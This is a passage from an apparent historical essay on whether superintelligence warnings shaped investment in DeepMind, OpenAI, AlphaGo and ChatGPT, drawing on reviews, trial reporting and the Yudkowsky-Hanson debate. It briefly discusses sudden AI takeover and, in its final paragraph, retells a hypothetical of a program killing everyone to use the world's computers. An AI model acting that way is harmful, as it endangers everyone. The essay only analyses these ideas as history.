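By 2013 DeepMind was short of money again. Salaries were rising, Thiel could not or would not provide enough, and Hassabis was spending half his time raising funds in California, which he hated. In December the company showed its program playing the Atari game Breakout at the main machine learning conference. Elon Musk, who had a small stake in DeepMind, had been bragging about the company to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which brought it to Google's attention.

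Edge's *Demis Hassabis* dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to January 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year, so no bidder had read it in print. The book therefore can't have influenced the sale, but the general arguments about risk could have. They had circulated for years, and Legg, for one, knew them well.

The bidding is interesting because the bidders differed so much in what they seem to have believed.

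| Bidder | Expected AI to matter enormously? | Feared it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Hassabis turned him down |
| Google, under Larry Page | Yes | No, by Musk's account | Bought DeepMind |
| Facebook, under Mark Zuckerberg | No, by Hassabis's account | Not known | Offered more than Google; Hassabis turned it down |

According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. If that is right, the highest offer came from the bidder least inclined to see DeepMind as a step toward AGI. Facebook could have wanted the company for other reasons, such as hiring a strong research team when every large company was trying to do the same. So by early 2014, a company with good results and staff who were hard to find elsewhere could attract a great deal of money even from a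 buyer who didn't see it as a step toward AGI. That supports those who think the demonstrations were enough.

Belief in AGI still affected who bought DeepMind, because Hassabis considered it when choosing among buyers, though it was probably not his main consideration. The LessWrong review concludes that he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, and that Musk's ability to raise the money looked doubtful without Thiel.

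This comparison covers only three bidders, and much of it relies on what Hassabis told one writer. People who sell a company for less than the top offer have a reason to recall that the top bidder didn't understand it. The Millicosm reviewer thinks Mallaby is soft on Hassabis, and complains that he never connects the doctored demos at Hassabis's game studio with later overpromising at Google DeepMind. Zuckerberg may also have understood that AI was important but chosen not to say so while negotiating.

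Fear of AI shaped the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google. He didn't fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, so he negotiated an oversight committee as well as a price, and invited Musk to sit on it.

### OpenAI's founders

Musk and Altman, the two men most responsible for OpenAI, had both written publicly about superintelligence before AlphaGo. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2014, before the book was out, that AGI might work and that it would be the biggest development in technology ever if it did. That post was not a warning, but in February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's book.

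In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in the litigation between them. OpenAI opened in December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Musk and Altman had therefore encountered warnings about superintelligence before the demonstrations, and the evidence is what they wrote at the time instead of what they remembered later.

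OpenAI was founded before the Go match, but earlier AI demonstrations had already taken place. Musk had a better view of what DeepMind could do than almost anyone outside it. He had owned a stake in the company, and he and Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby describes Hassabis's anger that they had listened to DeepMind's plans "and then used what they had heard to double-cross him".

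*The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) credits the founding of OpenAI to "rationalists and longtermists who believed that the Singularity was nigh" and who persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to act. The rationalists were members of the online movement around Yudkowsky, and longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the distant future. Farrell was reviewing Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a book about these ideas. His description fits what Altman wrote in 2015. It fits Musk less well, who was the largest early donor and had wanted to own an AI company since at least the bid for DeepMind.

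OpenAI's founders testified in April and May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, the OpenAI president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which accused them of betraying the nonprofit mission. Musk said OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist" in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, Musk thought he wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page accused him of favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

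According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Musk testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had all the money, computers and talent. Brockman told the jury that the technology was bigger than any corporation or individual, and that his main goal had always been the mission. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman says Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children after his death. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle.

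### What the testimony is worth

Musk and Altman have both said that they wanted OpenAI to develop AGI safely, for the benefit of humanity. Their agreement adds little to what Altman had already written in 2015, before the lawsuit between them, because both men needed the claim to be true. Musk had to show that the others had betrayed a charitable mission, and the defendants were unlikely to tell the nine jurors that they had never meant it.

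Musk's story about Page can't be the whole explanation, because Musk was worried before they quarreled. According to his own side, he had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 to safeguard it for humanity, and he gave his public warnings that same year. At most, the argument with Page turned an existing worry into a plan. Musk had good reason to want a jury to remember his story, and an insult is easier to remember than a gradual change of mind.

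*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer cross-examined Musk about emails, written before OpenAI was founded, on whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million, also acknowledged that he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. The judge remarked to the lawyers that Musk was now building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

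Musk's fear may still have been real. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone, and who doesn't trust Google with it, has a strong reason to want control himself. Fear and ambition would lead to much the same behaviour here, so the emails about control can't show which was stronger. They do show that Musk expected AI to be important enough to fight over, an idea he could have got from Kurzweil as easily as from Bostrom.

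In a tweet on 3 February 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky for the rise of AGI companies, but some of the tweet's claims are better supported than others. Accounts of the introduction to Thiel support the claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, which is good evidence about Altman himself but weaker evidence about colleagues he doesn't name.

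The claim that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI rests only on Altman's word, in a tweet he posted eight years after the decision. Alton repeats the claim but cites Altman. In the reporting on the trial, the founders explained the decision by Google, the mission and each other's wish for control, without mentioning Yudkowsky. Their accounts are compatible with Altman's, because Yudkowsky could have influenced what they believed about AI long before Google's lead began to trouble them, and witnesses in a dispute over a charity had no reason to bring him up.

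Altman may also have been joking when he praised Yudkowsky. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had told him on Twitter that they had never met, as far as he could remember, and that he was curious what other heroes Altman must have in mind. Later in February 2023, after Yudkowsky had predicted on a podcast that AI would kill everyone, Altman posted a picture of himself with Yudkowsky and the singer Grimes. Smoking Robot doubted that the picture was real and saw the exchange as a public feud in which Altman had "fired back". Farrell takes the admiration at face value and introduces Yudkowsky as someone Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize.

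If the remark was a joke, its most doubtful part is the claim that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. Such jokes usually exaggerate something real, and the details about DeepMind are accurate, though they don't establish how much credit Yudkowsky deserves.

### Warnings or the shared premise

Nearly everyone in this story had encountered the idea of superintelligence before AlphaGo, but much of what they had encountered was not a warning. This supports the combined account less than it might seem to, because that account is about warnings. They shared the premise that AGI is possible fairly soon and would matter enormously.

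Even Yudkowsky was hopeful at first. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he wanted people to bring about the singularity as quickly as they could. In a February mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote of the need for "Friendly AI researchers" who would develop friendly AIs. The message is weak evidence, since he was mostly discussing manners after a rumour that he had fought with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. But it agrees with the account that MIRI (2025), the former Singularity Institute, gives of its own history, in which it focused mainly on technical research aimed at making it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe from 2000 to about 2022, and only more recently turned to raising the alarm about the race.

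This makes it much less strange that some readers of the warnings went on to try to build AGI. People the institute persuaded in 2008 had learned that AGI was coming and that somebody careful should get it right, not that nobody should ever build it.

Farrell, following Becker, treats the hopeful and fearful writers as having created one "loosely shared vision". On this view it is a mistake to ask whether the warnings or the promises influenced readers, because readers took in both together. Farrell also suggests why fear might have had a disproportionate influence. He cites Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' dread of damnation drove the saving and hard work from which modern capitalism grew. He wonders whether something similar led people to build expensive AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, but adds, "Perhaps not."

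But some people accepted the premise about superintelligence without the fear. Page, if Musk describes him fairly, was one of them, and his company bought DeepMind. Musk had both the premise and the fear, and he tried to buy DeepMind at about the same time, so the fear made no visible difference to that decision. Hassabis also seems to have been moved mainly by hope. According to The Spectator Australia's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), he wants to create a machine that would occupy the place in the cosmos that people once gave to an all-powerful god.

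A change in one person over time would be better evidence. Altman is the closest case, because he held the premise in February 2014, was afraid by February 2015, and had a company by the end of that year. If he was already planning a laboratory before he read Bostrom, the premise was enough for him. If he made the plan afterwards, the warning looks more important, though Google was extending its lead in the same months, which alone might have moved him. Letters or diaries from 2014 could settle this.

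Some decisions also make sense only if the people making them were afraid. Someone who expected AI to bring utopia would not need to make an oversight committee a condition of sale, and would have little reason to set up a laboratory as a nonprofit to keep anyone from profiting too much from AGI. Choices like these show that the warnings had a separate effect.

Researchers could be motivated by curiosity without holding either belief. Mallaby recounts an exchange in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". According to TIME, Hinton thought until 2023 that human-level AI was a long way off, so he rejected the part of the shared premise that AGI was near. Yet his laboratory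 built AlexNet, one of the demonstrations that did most to bring money into the field.

The choices that only fear of superintelligence explains have lasted the least well. The Millicosm reviewer reports that DeepMind's oversight committee no longer exists and that Google has completely absorbed the company. OpenAI concluded by 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and by the time of the trial it was a commercial business worth $852 billion. The laboratories still exist, and people could have founded them out of hope about superintelligence alone.

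## How AlphaGo was read, and how Deep Blue had been read before it

Nearly all the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had encountered the idea of superintelligence before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so the exposure premise holds for them. The next two premises are that careful observers could have seen the match as a result about Go, and that people who knew the warnings were more likely than others to see it as a step toward AGI.

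### The match and the program

DeepMind announced AlphaGo in *Nature* on 27 January 2016. In private games the previous October, the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, although he won two of five informal games with less time per move. It played Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

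Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so no computer can check them all. AlphaGo used neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its policy network learned from human games and then from playing against itself, and it picked out moves worth considering. Its value network estimated who was winning in a position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then looked ahead along the promising moves and chose the one that most often led to a win.

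In the second game AlphaGo's 37th move looked so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and people still cite the move as a sign of machine creativity. But DeepMind gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him the game.

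The day before the match began, the forecasting researcher Brundage argued for a narrower reading in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He thought AlphaGo was impressive, but wanted people to take into account the hardware, data and effort that went into it. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, including some Go programming experts, and part of the search used features they had designed by hand. Rival programs had also been improving quickly by adding neural networks, including one at Facebook that only one or two people worked on.

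Brundage also saw reasons to read the result more broadly. AlphaGo's networks, without any search, beat every earlier program that used search, so they had learned something like strategy. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, which suggested to him that human players span a fairly small range of possible skill. DeepMind's methods also came from the same family as those used to learn Atari games.

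He reconciled the two readings by distinguishing general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general systems. DeepMind could reuse much of its method for another game, but the trained program could only play Go. He argued that progress on the first kind of method doesn't imply much progress on the second. The ambiguity premise holds for AlphaGo because someone who knew the technical details could defend the narrow reading without denying that the result mattered.

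Brundage also wrote before the match that a win for AlphaGo should make people more confident that its methods would scale up, while a loss might mean that some kinds of thinking were less suited to those methods than he had supposed. His article appeared on the website of an organisation that warns about AI, but he was willing to count a loss as evidence too.

### DeepMind's account and Bostrom's forecast

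After the match, DeepMind staff wrote on Google's blog that they had founded the company to create general-purpose AI. They called the result one small but significant step toward making machines smart and said it boded well for solving other problems. But they also said they were "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, which they described as the hallmark of AGI.

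Ten years later, Hassabis wrote about AlphaGo with more confidence. He said it had heralded the modern era of AI, and that the breakthroughs it set off were converging on a path to AGI, the company's ultimate goal, which was now "on the horizon". He had better evidence by 2026, including a program that predicts protein shapes and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. But he was also promoting Google's Gemini models, and hindsight makes progress look more direct than it was. The 2016 post is the better source for what DeepMind thought the match showed at the time.

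Neither post contains a warning, so a reader who took AlphaGo as a step toward AGI because DeepMind presented it that way would have got the idea from the hopes the company expressed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included a table of game-playing programs that showed Go as one of the last games where people were still ahead. The best Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur by 2012 and were gaining about one rank a year. If that continued, Bostrom wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it in 2016, so readers who remembered the forecast had a reason to think that AI was moving faster than expected.

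How much the win surprised people depended on which forecast they had seen. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, had expected to wait another decade. But according to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated a trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, an error of one year. The game researcher Michael Bowling, asked about a year before the news, said five years at most. In the United States, Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, compared the result with a Wired article less than two years old and called the experience "a little terrifying".

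Bostrom used chess to show that an early result can also mean the task was easier than people thought. He considered it reasonable that people had once expected a machine to need a good deal of general intelligence to play like a grandmaster, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be sufficient. He called such a program narrow because "it plays chess; it can do no other." He found it tempting to speculate that general reasoning might also have a surprisingly simple solution. But his clearest sign of AGI was language. He thought that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as a human adult would probably already have AGI or be very close to it.

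Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the most widely read of the warnings, already contained reasons to see AlphaGo as a narrow achievement. After the match, a careful reader might have revised a few forecast dates and kept waiting for a machine that could talk as a sign of general intelligence.

### How commentators, newspapers and viewers took it

Several commentators who cited Bostrom still kept the narrow reading. In *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, the physicist Gleiser cited warnings from Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking, but thought the jump from playing games to anything like human intelligence in a complex world was still huge. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) compared AlphaGo with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages it received. Within 24 hours people had taught Tay racist and sexist ideas, and Microsoft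 turned it off. The article concluded that AI in a game with fixed rules is very different from AI in an unpredictable world, and it used Bostrom as a guide to the danger.

The warnings seem to have influenced what these writers worried about, but they didn't lead either writer to conclude that AGI was close. In terms of the earlier invented example, the warnings raised the stakes but left the probability about the same.

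Other people read AlphaGo as a step toward AGI without mentioning Bostrom. *Move 37, or how AI can change the world*, a HuffPost contributor piece, called the two famous moves "pointers" to a world that general AI would change. During the match, MetaFilter users argued about AlphaGo in a thread called *Another one bites the dust* (2016). One dismissed the objection that such programs don't learn as humans do by noting that a 747 doesn't flap its wings. Another relayed Musk's remark that AlphaGo was a decade more advanced than he had thought, and told people to hold on to their hats. Musk had read Bostrom and publicly recommended him, so some of the excitement may have come indirectly from the warnings, but it could equally have come from Musk's reputation as an engineer or his past stake in DeepMind. A few posts and articles can't show which reading was more common.

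Minocher (2024) points out in *The technological drama of AI* that much of the press coverage treated the match as a contest between man and machine, and cites a study of Chinese and American newspapers by Curran and colleagues. They counted the ways reports framed the program and closely read the arguments about what separates people from machines. They found that Chinese reports presented AlphaGo as harmless more often than American reports did, which they attributed to cultural differences, including different understandings of Go.

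According to the Computer History Museum, the investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee calls the AlphaGo match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into spending more on science. Lee argues that AlphaGo led China to put billions of dollars into AI to catch up with the United States and perhaps overtake it.

These findings are consistent if the newspapers and Lee were discussing different threats. A reporter can present a program as harmless to humanity while an official worries that another country built it. If Lee is right, a demonstration prompted a great deal of investment in a place where the idea of dangerous machines was less prominent, which is evidence against the view that investment needed the warnings. Chinese planners still needed some explanation of why a board game mattered, and Lee's comparison supplies one drawn from the Cold War rather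 than from warnings about superintelligence.

Lee's claim deserves some caution. He invests in AI, and he makes the argument in a book about the rivalry between the two countries. The timing fits, since China published a national AI plan in July 2017. But by then AlphaGo had also beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and Chinese technology companies had their own reasons to invest. Newspaper framing is also weak evidence of what officials had read.

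The fear was more personal among the 22 people interviewed for *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study with Korean government funding, about how their views of AI changed as they followed the match. They spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and dreaded that it might come back as a threat to their existence. Their dread resembles Bostrom's warning, but it also resembles the plot of many films. With so few interviews and no group that hadn't followed the match, the study can't separate these possible sources.

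Fear of AI was already common when AlphaGo beat Lee. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, reported a British survey in which 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared it would take over jobs. The survey came out in the same week as Lee's defeat, so most respondents had probably answered before the match ended. Conn also mentions news reports that many South Koreans feared AI more after the match.

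### What Go players made of it

Minocher studied 837 posts from 2016 to 2020 with "AlphaGo" in the title on r/baduk, an online Go forum, along with newsletters of the American Go Association, and found that Go players resisted the grandest claims about the program. When *Nature* announced the win over Fan Hui, its editors described AlphaGo as an intuitive computer and predicted that such machines would become oracles that "demand faith". Players replied that Fan Hui wasn't the opponent who mattered, and many doubted that AlphaGo would beat Lee.

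One player asked what AlphaGo could do for the game. The most popular answer was that programs like it could analyse endgames, create practice problems and help amateurs review their own games. Others insisted that even an unbeatable program would not have solved Go, because nobody would know whether its moves were the best possible. It would only take over the role that top professionals already had. After AlphaGo beat Lee, the Korean Baduk Association gave it an honorary 9-dan, the highest rank. Minocher stresses that the association did so after professionals had spent months examining the games, rather than on faith.

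The forum posts are good evidence for the narrow reading because the users could judge the moves for themselves. But a post about the future of humanity would have been off topic on a Go forum, so someone who asked about endgames there might have worried about superintelligence elsewhere. Most of the users were also in North America, so the posts are weaker evidence about Korea, where the match made the strongest impression.

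The "oracle" language came from the editors of a scientific journal. Minocher attributes the press's story of superhuman ability mostly to journalists' reliance on what the company published, and risk arguments play no part in that explanation.

### AlphaGo Zero and two theories of AI progress

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. A single network replaced the earlier two, and the designers dropped the hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version so far.

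Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated years earlier whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and they disagreed about what this result meant. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it favoured his side. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter far more than an AI's basic design. But AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved, and a single laboratory had pulled far ahead in about two years with a simpler system.

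Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as programs that sort lists. AlphaGo Zero was one more, and finding another gives little evidence about how many AGI would need. He argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, so the basic design of any one tool matters less. Discussing an earlier Go program on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had argued that a small team can make a sudden leap with one product, but AGI would have to be competent across almost everything that matters to an economy. That makes AGI more like a nation, and nations grow steadily because many teams contribute and share what they learn.

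Yudkowsky's best argument is that if human expertise were the main barrier to fast progress, a program that did without it should have been weaker. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as much experience as it needs. A program can't learn medicine in three days by treating imaginary patients, because it has no reliable way to find out who would have recovered. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. That is a good answer about the speed of learning, but it doesn't solve the lack of data in other fields.

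Later results extended the method but did not settle the matter. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero, a version that could learn chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, won 155 of 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. Hassabis credits the approach with helping a later system prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. These results show more generality than a Go program alone could, but in formal proofs, as in board games, a computer can check whether the system has succeeded.

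His claim about speed depends on the starting date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, so programs took 47 years to beat a professional and then about two more to surpass every professional. Someone interested in how long AI takes to become useful will notice the first period, while someone worried about losing control will notice the second. Brundage's figures suggest that hardware explains part of the final improvement.

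After DeepMind described its methods, Go players built an open alternative, Leela Zero. This looks more like Hanson's world of shared innovations than one in which a single laboratory pulls ahead. But DeepMind chose to publish, and a company with a dangerous lead might not.

Hanson's reply also has weaknesses. By counting AlphaGo Zero as one more tool, he treats all tools as equal, but a program that can learn several games is surely more general than one that sorts lists. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of broadly capable systems once they exist. That is reasonable, but anyone who fears a sudden takeover would want evidence before then.

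Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against such fast progress. The result could still support his theory. If his theory gave it a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 5%, neither man would have expected it, but it would double the odds of Yudkowsky's theory relative to Hanson's. If Hanson's theory also gave it 10%, because sudden leaps are normal in specialised software, the odds wouldn't change. The two men mostly disagreed about how likely the result was under Hanson's theory, and neither had written down an estimate in advance.

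Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement is an unusually clear case of people fitting one result into different theories. Exposure to the warnings can't explain it, because both men knew the literature very well. Hanson's economics led him to see a product improvement where Yudkowsky saw a preview of a takeover. But Yudkowsky also wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and he concluded that AGI would arrive suddenly once somebody found the missing ingredient.

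When the first AlphaGo appeared, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo* objected to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm, arguing that people could have said the same when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. At that time, searching through many possibilities had seemed to be the foundation of intelligence, and the rest had seemed to be engineering.

### Deep Blue

History supported the commenter's view. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who had won their first match the year before. Programs like Deep Blue choose moves by looking ahead. A player may have up to 38 legal moves, so looking four moves deep means checking about two million positions, and looking eight deep means checking more than four trillion. Programs save effort by abandoning a line as soon as they find a good reply to it. This can cut the 38 options to about six, reducing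 an eight-move search to roughly 1.7 million positions.

According to the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue relied mostly on software techniques from twenty years earlier and won mainly through speed. It could examine 200 million positions a second. Programmers wrote its rules for judging positions, and it didn't learn as AlphaGo did.

People compared Deep Blue's win to the moon landing, as Hassabis later did with AlphaGo's first win over Lee. Bory's *Deep new* (2019) compared coverage of the two matches in newspapers, magazines, books, live broadcasts and documentaries. It found that IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind, whereas DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, un-humanlike partner from which people could learn. Minocher thinks this contrast is overstated, because reporters still described AlphaGo's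 match as man against machine and the public had no access to the program.

If Bory is roughly right, the company behind the machine told a friendlier story in 2016 than in 1997, yet the viewers in *Us vs. Them* were still frightened. The 1997 match had shown that a machine's victory could be alarming when far fewer people had read about superintelligence. Good and Vinge had published by then, but Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* did not appear until 1998, in a small journal of futures studies. It argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. By the time AlphaGo played in public, his 2014 book had become a best-seller, as The New Yorker noted.

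Experts' reactions differed more than the public's. Deep Blue's makers didn't claim that it was intelligent, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would sit there. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had once considered chess a central problem, complained that work on chess had produced no new theories of intelligence. Kasparov at first thought he had seen real intelligence in some of Deep Blue's moves. Twenty years later, in City A.M.'s *20 years since Deep Blue*, he considered it a misconception to call the machine AI, because it didn't learn.

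Experts had read the warnings by the time of AlphaGo, but a lot else had changed since Deep Blue, so the warnings may not be why they saw AlphaGo as a step toward AGI.

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of moves | Very fast search, with judgements that programmers wrote | Search guided by networks that learned from games |
| Use of the method elsewhere | Little interest to AI researchers | Related methods had already learned Atari games |
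| Sponsor's aims | Beat Kasparov and sell computers | Develop general-purpose AI and show its promise |
| State of the field | Search-based AI out of favour | Neural networks improving fast at images and speech |
| Writing on superintelligence | A few essays with a small readership | A best-seller, and public warnings from Musk and Hawking |

Any of the first four differences could have made experts more inclined to see AlphaGo as progress toward AGI, even if nobody had written about the danger. The difference in the sponsors' aims is the least clear-cut of the four. Distillations magazine describes Deep Blue as a machine designed to defeat Kasparov and sell more IBM computers through the publicity. But IBM also promised that the technology would help develop drugs, identify DNA and manage nuclear arsenals, much as DeepMind later promised help with disease and climate change.

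Later developments also affected how people remember each match. Chess engines mostly got better at chess, while DeepMind could point to its work on proteins and mathematics. Twenty years after Deep Blue, Vice's *How Garry Kasparov Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* reported that general AI was still a long way off and that the fear of it hadn't changed.

The history of computer chess provides a better argument against the importance of the warnings. Bostrom quotes experts of the late 1950s who thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." They were reading a game as a step toward AGI before Good's paper, and decades before *Superintelligence*. By Bostrom's own account, the AI pioneers mostly did not consider that machines might go on to surpass people, or that their work might be dangerous. They read chess this way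 because they thought playing it was close to the whole of intelligence.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, is a fairer comparison with AlphaGo than Deep Blue is. It reached championship level by playing against itself, so it shared AlphaGo's most suggestive feature, at a time when few people were reading about superintelligence. If experts then saw it as a step toward AGI, learning from experience was probably enough to give them that impression. If they saw only a strong backgammon player, the later writing about superintelligence would look more important, but so would the rise of neural networks in between and the lack of a televised match against a champion.

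## How ChatGPT was read by users, companies and researchers

When Sam Altman announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he presented it as a new way to use computers and did not mention AGI, OpenAI's stated goal. In the launch thread, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reposted on its third anniversary, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal" and called ChatGPT an early demo with a lot of limitations. VentureBeat (2022) reported on launch day that he also credited science fiction with having foreseen such interfaces.

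OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. Willison quotes a Forbes article in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "None of us were that enamored by it". According to Forbes, the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had excited the industry. In a later blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always known some tipping point would start the AI revolution, and was surprised that it turned out to be ChatGPT.

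OpenAI's staff had thought about AGI for years but did not see ChatGPT as a milestone, probably because they had been using similar models for so long. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI researcher, said that staff forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders. Their reaction counts against the idea that years of thinking about AGI made people see milestones everywhere. The number of people who used ChatGPT did surprise the staff, but that is evidence of demand and only weak evidence of how close AGI is.

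In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reposted a passage.

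The email is about an open model, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. But it shows that Altman expected releasing a model to steer investors' money away from rivals. He could have wanted fewer competitors for business reasons, or because he thought, as Hassabis did, that AGI would be safer with fewer companies racing toward it. Altman gives no safety reason in the published passage.

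### What the first users compared it with

One way to tell how people interpreted ChatGPT is by what they compared it with and what they did next. Someone who compares it with a search engine or the iPhone is judging it as a product. This commercial reading takes a narrow view of what the technology is, but it can still justify enormous investment. Someone who starts guessing when AGI will arrive, or worries about losing control of ChatGPT's successors, is reading it as a step toward AGI.

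Most coverage in ChatGPT's first week was commercial or narrow. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (Carpenter, 5 December 2022) treated the chatbot as a possible rival to Google. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collected headlines from the same days saying that ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years and that the college essay was dead.

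Roose (2022), a New York Times columnist, reported in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* that more than a million people had signed up in five days. They used it to write jokes and school essays and to fix computer code. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily barred ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. Roose left open whether ChatGPT was the beginning of the end of white-collar work or just a nifty tool for students, jokers and customer service departments.

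Roose began by saying that, like most nerds who read science fiction, he had often wondered how society would greet true artificial intelligence. Altman also referred to science fiction on launch day. Neither man cited a warning about superintelligence, but whoever wrote one viral prompt knew the risk literature well enough to joke about it. The prompt asked ChatGPT to explain AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, in the voice of a man who keeps bragging about his pumpkins. People familiar with that literature were probably more common among early users on Twitter than among the public, so those users' reactions are a poor guide to everyone else's.

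Musk saw ChatGPT as a step toward AGI almost immediately. According to Fortune (2022), he wrote on 3 December that it was "scary good" and that "We are not far from dangerously strong AI." He had recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, so he fits the claim that readers of the warnings were more likely to see demonstrations as steps toward AGI. But he had been saying similar things for eight years, and ChatGPT may have prompted him to repeat them without changing his mind.

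Altman agreed with Musk that dangerously strong AI was close, in the sense of AI that poses a huge cybersecurity risk, and added that "we could get to real AGI in the next decade" (*ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress*, 2022). The Independent's *World's most powerful AI chatbot will soon 'look like a boring toy'* reports that he also warned that month of "scary moments" as developers rush to build human-level systems. By February 2023, he was saying that current tools "aren't very scary" but that potentially scary ones might not be far off (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools*). Altman apparently saw ChatGPT as an early step toward AGI, so he could describe it to customers as a limited demo and talk about AGI with Musk in the same week without contradicting himself.

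Some people learned of ChatGPT and the warnings together. In *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, Lopez (2022) introduced the chatbot to readers of the New York Times's general morning newsletter on 8 December. He began with its essays and jokes, then turned to experts who feared human extinction. He cited a survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. He also retold an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, about a program that kills everyone so it can use the world's computers to estimate a number.

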